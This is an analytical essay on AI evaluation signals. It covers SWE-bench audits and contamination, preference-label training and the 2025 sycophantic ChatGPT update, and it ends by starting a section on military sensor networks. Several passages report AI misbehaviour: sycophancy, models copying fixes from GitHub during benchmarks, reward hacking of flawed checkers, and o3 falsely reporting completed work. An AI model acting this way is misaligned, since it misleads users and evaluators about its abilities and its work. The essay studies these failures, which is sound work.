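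OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the tasks, and three people checked each one independently. It dropped a task if any of the three saw a serious problem. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in all. It chose 500 of the remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified.

The best score for OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Some of this increase could have come from removing harder tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that the reviewers had removed many impossible ones.

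Verified then spread quickly. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic included Verified scores among their headline figures when they launched models. It also cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs, which found that outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. By then customers expected a Verified score, so developers had a reason to report one whether or not they trusted the tests.

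### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the leading score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

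| Flaw | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require one particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% |
| Wide tests, which check behaviour the description never mentions | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% |

One of the narrow tests comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Pylint includes a program that draws diagrams of code structure, and a user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, which state what kind of data a variable holds. The user's example declared `a` to be a string, and the diagram was supposed to show `a : String`. A model attempting the task gets little more information than this.

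The programmer who originally fixed the problem wrote a new function to look up type hints and called it `get_annotation`. The test file imports that function by name. Suppose a model writes an equally good function called `read_type_hint`, so that the diagram now correctly shows `a : String`. When the scoring software loads the test file, the import of `get_annotation` fails and none of the file's tests run, so the model gets no credit for a working fix. The same test worked well for Pylint's maintainers because they only needed to check their own code.

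One task with wide tests comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. The original pull request fixed three issues and included tests for all three, but the benchmark's description covers only one. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked tasks that a strong model often failed. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the 500. If the reviewers were right, that is the minimum share of flawed tasks in the benchmark, and it is well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%.

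Verified was probably not unusually bad, though. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major problems in 25.7% of all tasks but in only 14.1% of coding tasks. The agent makes mistakes too. On one coding benchmark, only 58.3% of its findings closely matched the maintainers' list of faults, although that list was incomplete.

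### Remembered answers

OpenAI's other complaint was contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Developers train models on public code, and the answers to SWE-bench were public before the benchmark existed. OpenAI had warned about this when it released Verified.

OpenAI tested for contamination by having GPT-5 try to get GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to reveal the answers. GPT-5 had each task's description, original fix and tests, and 15 turns in which to vary its questions. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed. When a reply suggested strong contamination, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away itself.

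All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini recalled the exact change to a rule for checking usernames, including the line numbers. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI published examples like these instead of a count, so the probe shows that the models had seen some of the answers but not how much this raised their scores.

Contamination does the most damage when the tests are also faulty, because a model trained on the answer can pass such a test much more easily than one that has only the task description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the setting had appeared in a later version of the software.

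This makes very high scores on Verified hard to interpret. According to R&D World (2026), Anthropic reported 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 in June. That leaves about 25 failures, so Fable 5 must have passed at least 57 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had judged flawed. It may have memorized the answers or filled in the missing details correctly, or the reviewers may have been too strict.

### Five months of SWE-Bench Pro

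OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro while it worked on new tests of its own. The data company Scale AI had designed Pro with longer tasks in several programming languages, 731 of which are public. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, also moved its public dashboard to Pro, explaining in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that models were nearing the ceiling of earlier benchmarks.

Pro's builders had tried to address problems like the one in the Pylint task by adding written requirements and interface details to each issue. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this also changes what the benchmark measures, since working from a prepared specification differs from working from a user's complaint. Pro's paper acknowledged that the tests could still reject valid solutions.

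In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the best score on Pro's public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It also reported an audit of all 731 tasks, in which an automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the set. Separately, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. The engineers more often objected that tests checked too little. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so any faults there would raise both figures.

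The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one case in which the instructions asked for a single space but the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro. It had apparently steered other developers from Verified to a benchmark with a larger share of broken tasks, although the two audits are not strictly comparable. The February audit looked only at tasks that a model often failed, so it would have missed most tests that were too easy to pass. When OpenAI recommended Pro, it reported that it had checked for contamination and found less than in Verified, but it audited the quality of Pro's tasks only afterwards.

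The rapid rise in scores has more than one possible cause. A model that passes 80.3% of 731 tasks fails about 144, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 that the agents' review classed as broken. Some of those tasks had lenient tests. Models could also look up the answers. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that one leading model had copied the original fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that it solved only 237 of those once the team blocked access to the site.

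Dan and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, chose to repair the benchmark. They fixed 391 tasks and discarded 89, with 23 contracted engineers working a total of 404 hours. Not all 480 of these tasks had been unfair, because 223 of the repairs changed only the files that run the tests and read their results. Claude Opus 5 now resolves 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version. The repairs added one check to the hidden tests but otherwise left their content unchanged, and the scoring is still pass or fail. The tasks still come from public code that models may have memorised.

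### What pass/fail scoring discards

Better tests would make each pass more trustworthy, but the benchmark would still record only whether each attempt passed. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) measured what this leaves out.

They first found that pass/fail results could not reliably rank similar systems. On the official Verified leaderboard in September 2026, the top ten coding agents were within 3.6 percentage points of one another, and no two of them differed by more than chance could explain. Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's accepted patches. Correcting for this swapped the order of 8 out of 18 neighbouring pairs, but deleting the same share of passes at random swapped about as many.

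Pass/fail scoring also ignores how far a system exceeds the pass mark. In one task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work done through typed commands, an agent has to speed up a slow database query. The test times the new query, compares the time with a limit and then discards the measurement. Dong and colleagues reran 13 tasks of this kind and kept the measurements. Three models were tied on passes, and all three passed every attempt at a task to speed up a financial calculation. Claude Opus 5 typically made the calculation 10.9 times faster, and the other two made it 1.3 times faster.

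Their alternative gives graded credit. If J is the quantity a task measures, such as running time, the score for a valid solution is

score = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base),

where J_base is a starting value and J_ref is a strong reference solution. Scores below 0 count as 0 and scores above 3 count as 3. Suppose a program takes 8 seconds and an expert has cut this to 4. An agent that also reaches 4 seconds scores 1, an agent that reaches 2 seconds scores 2, and one that reaches 1 second scores 3. With a pass mark of 4 seconds, all three would get the same result.

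Raising the pass mark is of limited help. Dong and colleagues tested this on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests. When they set the mark at the level of the median human contestant, the ten best recent models tied. Setting it at the winner's level split those ten into two groups, but 89% of the older models scored zero on every task. The graded score separated the recent models into three groups and still gave every older model some credit. This result comes from one benchmark, and on some others the graded score ranked models no better than pass/fail.

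Graded scoring would also be hard to apply to SWE-bench. In a sample of 30 Verified tasks, Dong and colleagues found none whose tests measured a quantity such as speed. Fixing most reported bugs means producing the correct behaviour, and a test can only check whether that behaviour is present. Graded scoring would need tasks built around a measurable quantity, so Pro's builders could not simply have added it to the existing method of building tasks.

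Human programmers also want code that is easy to read and maintain, and passing the tests doesn't guarantee that. Senior SWE-Bench, from the data company Snorkel, grades these qualities too. Ehrenberg's *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 leads Fable 5 by 56.8% to 46.5% when the score counts only basic solutions, but Fable 5 leads by 29.1% to 15.9% when it also counts design and taste. Which ranking is more useful depends on whether the judge's taste matches that of the programmers who will maintain the code. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (2026) concludes that researchers still need to validate rubric scores as measures of quality.

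### GDPval, a more expensive alternative

OpenAI already had a benchmark built on different principles, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created its tasks from their real work, covering 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Because the experts write the tasks privately, the answers are less likely to be in a model's training data. Trained reviewers judge the finished work as a whole, so a good solution does not fail for using the wrong function name.

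In its February article OpenAI called this approach "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary". Much of the work has to be repeated for every model. If two reviewers each spent an hour on a model's answer to each of the 220 tasks that OpenAI has made public, judging one model would take 440 hours. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing Pro, and that repair serves every model tested on it. To test a model on SWE-bench, a developer pays only for computing time.

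OpenAI also offers an automated grader for the public tasks, which lowers the price, but the grader is only a proxy for the reviewers, and publishing the tasks exposes them to contamination. GDPval is not a direct substitute for a coding benchmark, since it covers many kinds of work and its results depend on human judgement. But it does show that OpenAI knew how to avoid the main faults of SWE-bench, at least if a developer was willing to pay, four months before it recommended Pro.

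### Who still reports the scores

Dong and colleagues checked 57 model cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, from seven leading labs. They found that the last one to report Verified appeared in April 2026. That date seems slightly too early, because a table in R&D World includes Verified scores for Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, taken from the document Anthropic published in June. The difference may come from which documents Dong and colleagues counted. OpenAI had already stopped reporting Verified, and the table has no Verified score for GPT-5.5.

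Pro has lasted longer than Verified. OpenAI reported it for GPT-5.5 in April, with a note about evidence of memorisation, and Anthropic reported it in June. In October, Dan and colleagues described Pro scores as widely reported in model releases, but they named no developers, and Scale AI has an interest in Pro's popularity. Ganhotra complained in November that labs keep reporting the scores with footnotes about memorisation, though the launches he cites date from April. By late 2026, Verified had largely disappeared from launches. Pro was probably still appearing in them, but it is unclear which developers still used it after OpenAI's July audit.

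Some companies now also report scores on private coding benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on one called Expert-SWE, without describing its tasks or testing any rival's model on it. A private benchmark is harder to contaminate, but nobody outside the company can check it for flawed tests like Pylint's.

Researchers have more reason than AI companies to stay with Verified. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) tested a new grading method on 500 reference fixes as late as November. Dong and colleagues could study the leaderboard only because it had public task-by-task results for its top 30 agents, a record that a new benchmark lacks at first, however good its tasks are.

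### Why the first replacement was so similar

OpenAI paid for more than 5,000 individual task reviews to create SWE-bench Verified, but that investment did not stop it from publicly disowning the benchmark 18 months later. The original SWE-bench team has also moved on to newer benchmarks, which, according to the SWE-bench website, require models to pursue broad goals or write whole programs from scratch.

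OpenAI also gave up less comparability than it might seem. Dong and colleagues found that only about a third of the agent results in a typical model card could be compared with those for the same lab's previous leading model, because labs kept changing the benchmark, its version or the software around the model.

OpenAI may also have had a competitive reason to leave Pro, on which GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%, against 80.0% for Fable 5. In mid-June, the research firm Artificial Analysis had replaced Pro with the test DeepSWE in its own coding index, after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's coding tool with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points on the index, one point behind the leader. Scale AI's own repairs confirm the audit's finding that Pro had many faults, but OpenAI had less to lose than Anthropic by reporting them.

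This complicates the idea, suggested by MMLU and ImageNet, that developers drop a benchmark when it stops setting them apart from competitors but tolerate errors in one that still does. Verified had both problems by February 2026, so its case doesn't show which one led OpenAI to drop it. But Pro still showed large differences between leading models when OpenAI withdrew its support. Either the errors were reason enough, or companies also readily give up a benchmark that shows them behind their competitors.

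The source of tasks outlasted any single benchmark. Verified, Pro and Pro V2 all use merged fixes from GitHub and the tests that came with them, and software that can run one of these benchmarks needs few changes to run the next. Star and Ruhleder described a similar pattern, in which a new system built on an installed base inherits its limits. Fresh issues would have been an easy remedy for contamination within the same method, since other researchers were already collecting them for SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench, but they would have come with the same kinds of narrow and wide tests.

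Avoiding those tests means paying experienced programmers to write tasks specifically for the benchmark, as OpenAI called for in July. If each task took one working day, replacing the 642 tasks in Pro V2 would take about 5,100 hours, nearly 13 times as long as the engineers spent on the repairs. A developer that wants a usable number this year therefore has good reason to choose the repaired version, even if it has never spent anything on SWE-bench. On this evidence, the low cost of building tasks from GitHub explains the replacement's similarity to SWE-bench better than lock-in does.

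## Human preference labels and the ChatGPT update withdrawn in 2025

AI companies can't check a condolence letter by running it, as they can a computer program. To judge answers like this, they have mostly relied on people who read two and choose the better one. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI believes a reward based on users' approval was part of the cause.

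The episode may not be a case of lock-in, even though OpenAI had trained on people's preferences for years and researchers had already described the flaw in doing so. The reward that OpenAI blamed was new, and AI companies have since spent heavily on signals that don't depend on anyone's preferences.

### From a choice to a reward

The method comes from work on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach a robot behaviours such as a backflip, but it was unclear how to write a formula to score them. Having a person score everything the robot did would have taken too long, so the team showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. Each comparison took three to five seconds. The team used the choices to train a reward model, which predicts human judgements,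 and then trained the robot to raise the predicted score. About an hour of human time was enough for a backflip.

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons partly because, in some tasks, people found them easier to give than absolute scores. The method was therefore meant from the beginning to make labels easy to collect.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied the method to the language model GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The team used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model to give any answer a single score. Finally, the language model wrote new answers,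 the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the language model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

The reward model turns scores into predicted choices with a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. If answers A and B have scores rA and rB, then

probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Suppose a user asks whether antibiotics will cure a cold. Answer A explains that they won't and scores 1.4, while answer B recommends trying them and scores 0.4. The model predicts that 73% of people will choose A. If a contractor chooses A, training pushes the two scores slightly further apart. If the contractor chooses B, training pushes them closer together, about 2.7 times as hard, because the prediction was further from the result.

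Training on human preference labels worked well. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

OpenAI could instead have used the large public collections of language tasks that researchers had already compiled. Most of those tasks were easy for software to grade, such as classifying a text or answering a factual question. Ouyang and colleagues found that such tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. They also trained GPT-3 on two of the public collections, and contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. Preference labels therefore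 entered language-model training as an expensive replacement for a signal that was already available, which is the opposite of lock-in.

### What a comparison leaves out

A click on the better answer doesn't record why the person chose it or how much better it was. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposed letting people enter a value between 0 and 1 instead. Collecting many clicks recovers some of the missing information, since an answer that nearly everyone chooses will get a much higher score than its rival. But the size of a majority shows how consistently people choose, which can differ from how much the choice matters.

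Suppose 95 of 100 people prefer an answer with a warm opening to the same answer without one. The formula converts this into a score difference of 2.9. In another pair, one answer gives a dangerous dose of a medicine, but few readers know enough to notice. Only 60 of 100 choose the safe answer, which gives a score difference of 0.4. The reward model would therefore add about seven times as much to an answer's score for the warm opening as for the correct dose.

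Contractors also have to guess what somebody else wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their labellers were not the users who had written the prompts. The contractors who supplied training data agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. They also don't see whether the advice turned out well a month later.

These gaps matter most for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five AI assistants from three companies. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The team, mostly at Anthropic, also analysed 15,000 of the company's preference comparisons. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, although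 truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

A modest preference for agreement among the people who label answers can make a model agree with users much more often. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of the training step, in which each answer's probability is multiplied by e raised to the power of its reward times the training strength. Suppose a model initially agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and answers that agree score 1 point more than answers that correct the mistake. That gap could arise from labellers preferring agreement in only 73% of comparisons. After training, the model would agree 40% of the time at strength 1, 65% at strength 2 and 97% at strength 5.

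Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which the user holds a false belief, generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring answer from a larger batch made sycophancy more common on those prompts but rarer on the rest, so training on these rewards should often reduce sycophancy.

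Three years after Sharma's study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) were more sceptical of the human labels. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they pointed out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. They used an AI grader to rate how far answers in three preference datasets supported the user's claims. The table gives, in percentage points, the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

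| Dataset | All claims | Correct factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowdworkers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public site) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. The large gap for invalid claims in Chatbot Arena is worrying, but the slight gap in the opposite direction in Community Alignment shows that people comparing responses don't always favor flattery. The results seem to depend a great deal on whom a developer asks and what it asks them about.

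Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts may share the mistake in the prompt, and so prefer the answer that repeats it. This might explain part of the difference, since Chatbot Arena's voters rate answers in their own conversations. But the datasets also differ in their topics, models and instructions, so the comparison can't confirm the conjecture.

### The April 2025 update

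ChatGPT users can rate answers to their own prompts with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) that it trains ChatGPT on several rewards at once, based on factors such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update to GPT-4o added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also suspected that the update's changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT use information from earlier conversations, had contributed. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that separated the causes.

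A small change in how rewards are weighted can reverse which answer training favours, even if the rewards themselves stay the same. For example, the main reward might favour a frank answer by 1 point while the thumbs reward favours a flattering one by 3. If the thumbs reward counts for 20% of the total, the frank answer wins 0.8 to 0.6, but at 30% the flattering answer wins 0.9 to 0.7.

OpenAI's checks before release gave conflicting results. Its offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of users and compare their behaviour with that of other users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that several candidate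 versions were A/B tested. Users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI wrote that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that their hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a somewhat different account, in which the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI's managers had favourable numbers and unfavourable impressions, and relied on the numbers.

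None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users and severe harms. A sycophancy test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022 and Sharma and colleagues had published theirs, with the code and data, in 2023.

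OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about the model's absurd praise. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In the May post, it also committed to treating behaviour problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It would also give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests, and let some users volunteer to try new versions early.

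The withdrawal was only a partial remedy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version OpenAI restored, a March update called GG, was also sycophantic. The company kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. Going back further would have lost those gains, because OpenAI combines many changes in one update and could not quickly remove the flattery alone.

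The reporters also found nearly 50 cases in 2025 of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Three of those people died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't account for a problem that lasted through the spring and summer.

A more thorough change came in August with GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring answers for sycophancy in realistic conversations and using the score as a reward in training. On a fixed test where lower is better, the standard GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early tests with real users, the rate of sycophantic answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. If similar scorers produced both the reward and the results, some of this improvement may reflect the scorers' biases, as Goodhart's law would suggest. However, an outside comparison by psychiatrists at Stanford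 University, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, also favored GPT-5, finding it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that sycophancy is built into training on positive preferences, because a choice between two answers reflects both quality and agreeableness, and collecting more such choices can't separate them. OpenAI's remedy partly supports this, because it used a separate score for sycophancy. But the Community Alignment data suggest that collecting preferences better can also reduce the problem, so "built in" is probably too strong.

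In October 2025, OpenAI updated the default model again after working with more than 170 mental health experts. It reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards for conversations with people in distress. It also added tests, including one for emotional reliance.

OpenAI kept using people's preferences. In August, the software that chooses which GPT-5 model handles a request was learning from users' preference rates, measured correctness, and other signals. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to the announcement set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

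### Lock-in, haste or a wrong weight

The thumbs reward was not a case of lock-in, because OpenAI had just added it and started withdrawing the update four days after the rollout began. The April post mentions thumbs feedback as a regular part of training, so the company may have used it in some form before, but even then the weight given to it was new. The simplest explanation for the model's behaviour is that this signal was weighted wrongly, and OpenAI's own teams reached the same conclusion, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

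ChatGPT already had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, so the data from them was easy to add to training. That probably influenced which new reward OpenAI tried. But OpenAI also had a sensible reason to want this data, because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong.

Past investment more plausibly influenced OpenAI's decision to release HH after its testers had objected, which the weighting doesn't explain. In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company, which it later acquired, to track how often people used ChatGPT. Turley recalled that this was controversial because staff had previously cared more about impressive research. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure and OpenAI had regular figures for it, while the testers could offer only an impression.

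Still, OpenAI would probably have cared about return rates even if it had only just bought the software to track them. It sells subscriptions and was under pressure to justify its valuation, so for the part of the company that needed growth, the return rate was close to the goal itself. This also explains why managers still had a target for daily users after the episode had shown how misleading popularity could be.

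OpenAI launched the update without a sycophancy test more likely because nobody had made sycophancy a condition of launch than because of haste. This resembles the streetlight effect, in that managers relied on the qualities they could already measure. They could have corrected this with modest effort, but did so only after a public embarrassment. Haste may also have contributed, since OpenAI was already working on a test and could have waited for it. But neither the company nor the reporters describe a deadline that forced the release, and OpenAI had discussed the risk "for a while".

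### Replacing the human rater

Developers had been looking for alternatives to human labels well before this. One is AI feedback, in which a language model compares or scores the answers, often using a written list of criteria called a rubric. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues mentioned AI-generated preferences as a recent approach. A developer can switch to AI feedback without rebuilding the rest of the pipeline, because the training software still receives a preference or a score.

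Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had an AI judge write rubrics from them. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on versions of the rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 training steps, the emphasised rubrics had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. Randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others. So a carelessly written rubric can encourage sycophancy, but the effect was small even with values chosen to produce it.

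A larger change is to reward only what software can check, such as the final answer to a mathematics problem or a program that passes its tests. OpenAI used rewards like these to train o1, its first reasoning model. Flattery doesn't earn a reward here, because how an answer sounds has no effect on the check. But the model can still exploit mistakes in the checker, and SWE-bench has shown that flawed tests are common.

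To use such rewards for longer jobs, developers need training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can act and software can score the result. One might be a copy of a spreadsheet program with a task such as building a table of revenue by region. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, gathered information from 18 people at AI labs and companies that build environments. Most of those who discussed prices put a single task at $200 to $2,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product like Slack. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that a copy of a website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them.

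In September 2025, the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. A developer attached to its old labels would be unlikely to consider spending that much. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task. At that rate, a developer that trains on a useless $500 task to save money wastes nearly five times the task's price on computing. It therefore has a strong reason to replace a poor signal, however much it cost to set up.

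Buyers also seem to be checking the data they buy. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that model developers have begun calculating the return on purchased data and running ablations, which remove one ingredient to see whether it made a difference. Some have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be a mess. Arkes and Blumer observed the opposite behaviour in people who had already paid for something.

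### The labelling companies adapt

AI developers still pay people to judge answers, despite the change of signal. Mercor, a company that recruits lawyers, doctors and other professionals for this work, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, adds that about 91% of this revenue came from AI model developers and that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors.

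Mercor is also moving into training environments. Riley (2026), in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, reported its purchase of a specialist in July. Barber and Denain found that Surge, Handshake and Turing, which also used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now sell environments too. One founder told them that these companies' main advantage is their ability to staff a project quickly.

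This makes it easier for AI labs to switch, because they can keep the same supplier and ask its experts to write tasks and scoring rules instead of comparing answers. The installed base has survived, but in this case it has probably helped the new signal spread.

Other developers also buy labelled data, which is a further reason to doubt that developers keep using old labels only because of sunk costs. The six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies, according to a Forbes estimate reported in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. OpenAI's past spending isn't a sunk cost for these labs, so they presumably buy the data because they find it useful. But the estimate covers a broad category of services and doesn't show how much of the money goes on preference comparisons.

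### Why mathematics and code came first

Developers may have chosen checkable rewards because they are more valid than human preferences, or because the answers and tests already existed. The order of adoption suggests that availability mattered a lot. Mathematics and coding came first, and a mathematics problem with a known answer needs hardly any environment, while software projects already come with tests. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities, and another interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking. If so, developers are moving on from the tasks that were easy to check as the benefits diminish.

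Validity was also a good reason to start with mathematics. The correct answer to an equation doesn't depend on what the user hopes to hear, while a rater who can't solve the equation may prefer a confident mistake. We would expect mathematics to come first under either explanation, so the order alone doesn't show which is right.

The later spending is more informative, because labs paid for a copy of Slack with tasks and graders attached when no ready-made one existed. OpenAI also built environments to correct its o3 model's tendency to give false reports of what it had done. It gave GPT-5's reasoning model impossible tasks, for example by disabling the tools it needed, and rewarded it for reporting that it could not finish. No existing answer key would have worked, since the right response was to report failure. On a test of browsing with broken tools, 11% of the GPT-5 model's answers were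 deceptive, compared with 61% of o3's.

Developers still look for work they can score. A founder explained the growing demand for office tasks by saying that labs focus on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Buyers worry most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, and builders may have to repair an environment many times to prevent it. These accounts come largely from people who sell or use environments and may overrate their importance.

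Conversations like those that went wrong in 2025 are much harder to fit into this system. No program can check whether a chatbot should have encouraged a lonely person's business idea, and the user's immediate approval is a poor guide. When OpenAI wanted to improve ChatGPT's answers to people in distress, it returned to human judgement, this time from clinicians.

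## Sensor networks and AI in the US military

OpenAI could collect ratings from ChatGPT's users at almost no cost because the buttons were already there, but the US military has had to pay for most of its signals. Since the late 1990s it has committed tens of billions of dollars to sensors and the networks that carry their data. If past spending on measurement keeps an organisation attached to a signal, the effect should be easy to find here, but most of what has persisted for decades is something other than the sensors.

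### Network-centric warfare

In January 1998, Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka, a technical adviser to the Pentagon's Joint Staff, proposed what they called network-centric warfare in an article. Companies had gained an advantage by linking their computers and reorganising their work around shared information, and Cebrowski and Garstka thought armed forces could do the same. *Network-Centric Warfare (NCW)* (Gunderson, 2009) restates their advice that the military should connect its weapons and sensors through modern computer networks and change its procedures as quickly as the technology changed. Units that saw the same picture of the battlefield and understood their commander's aim could then coordinate among themselves without waiting for orders.

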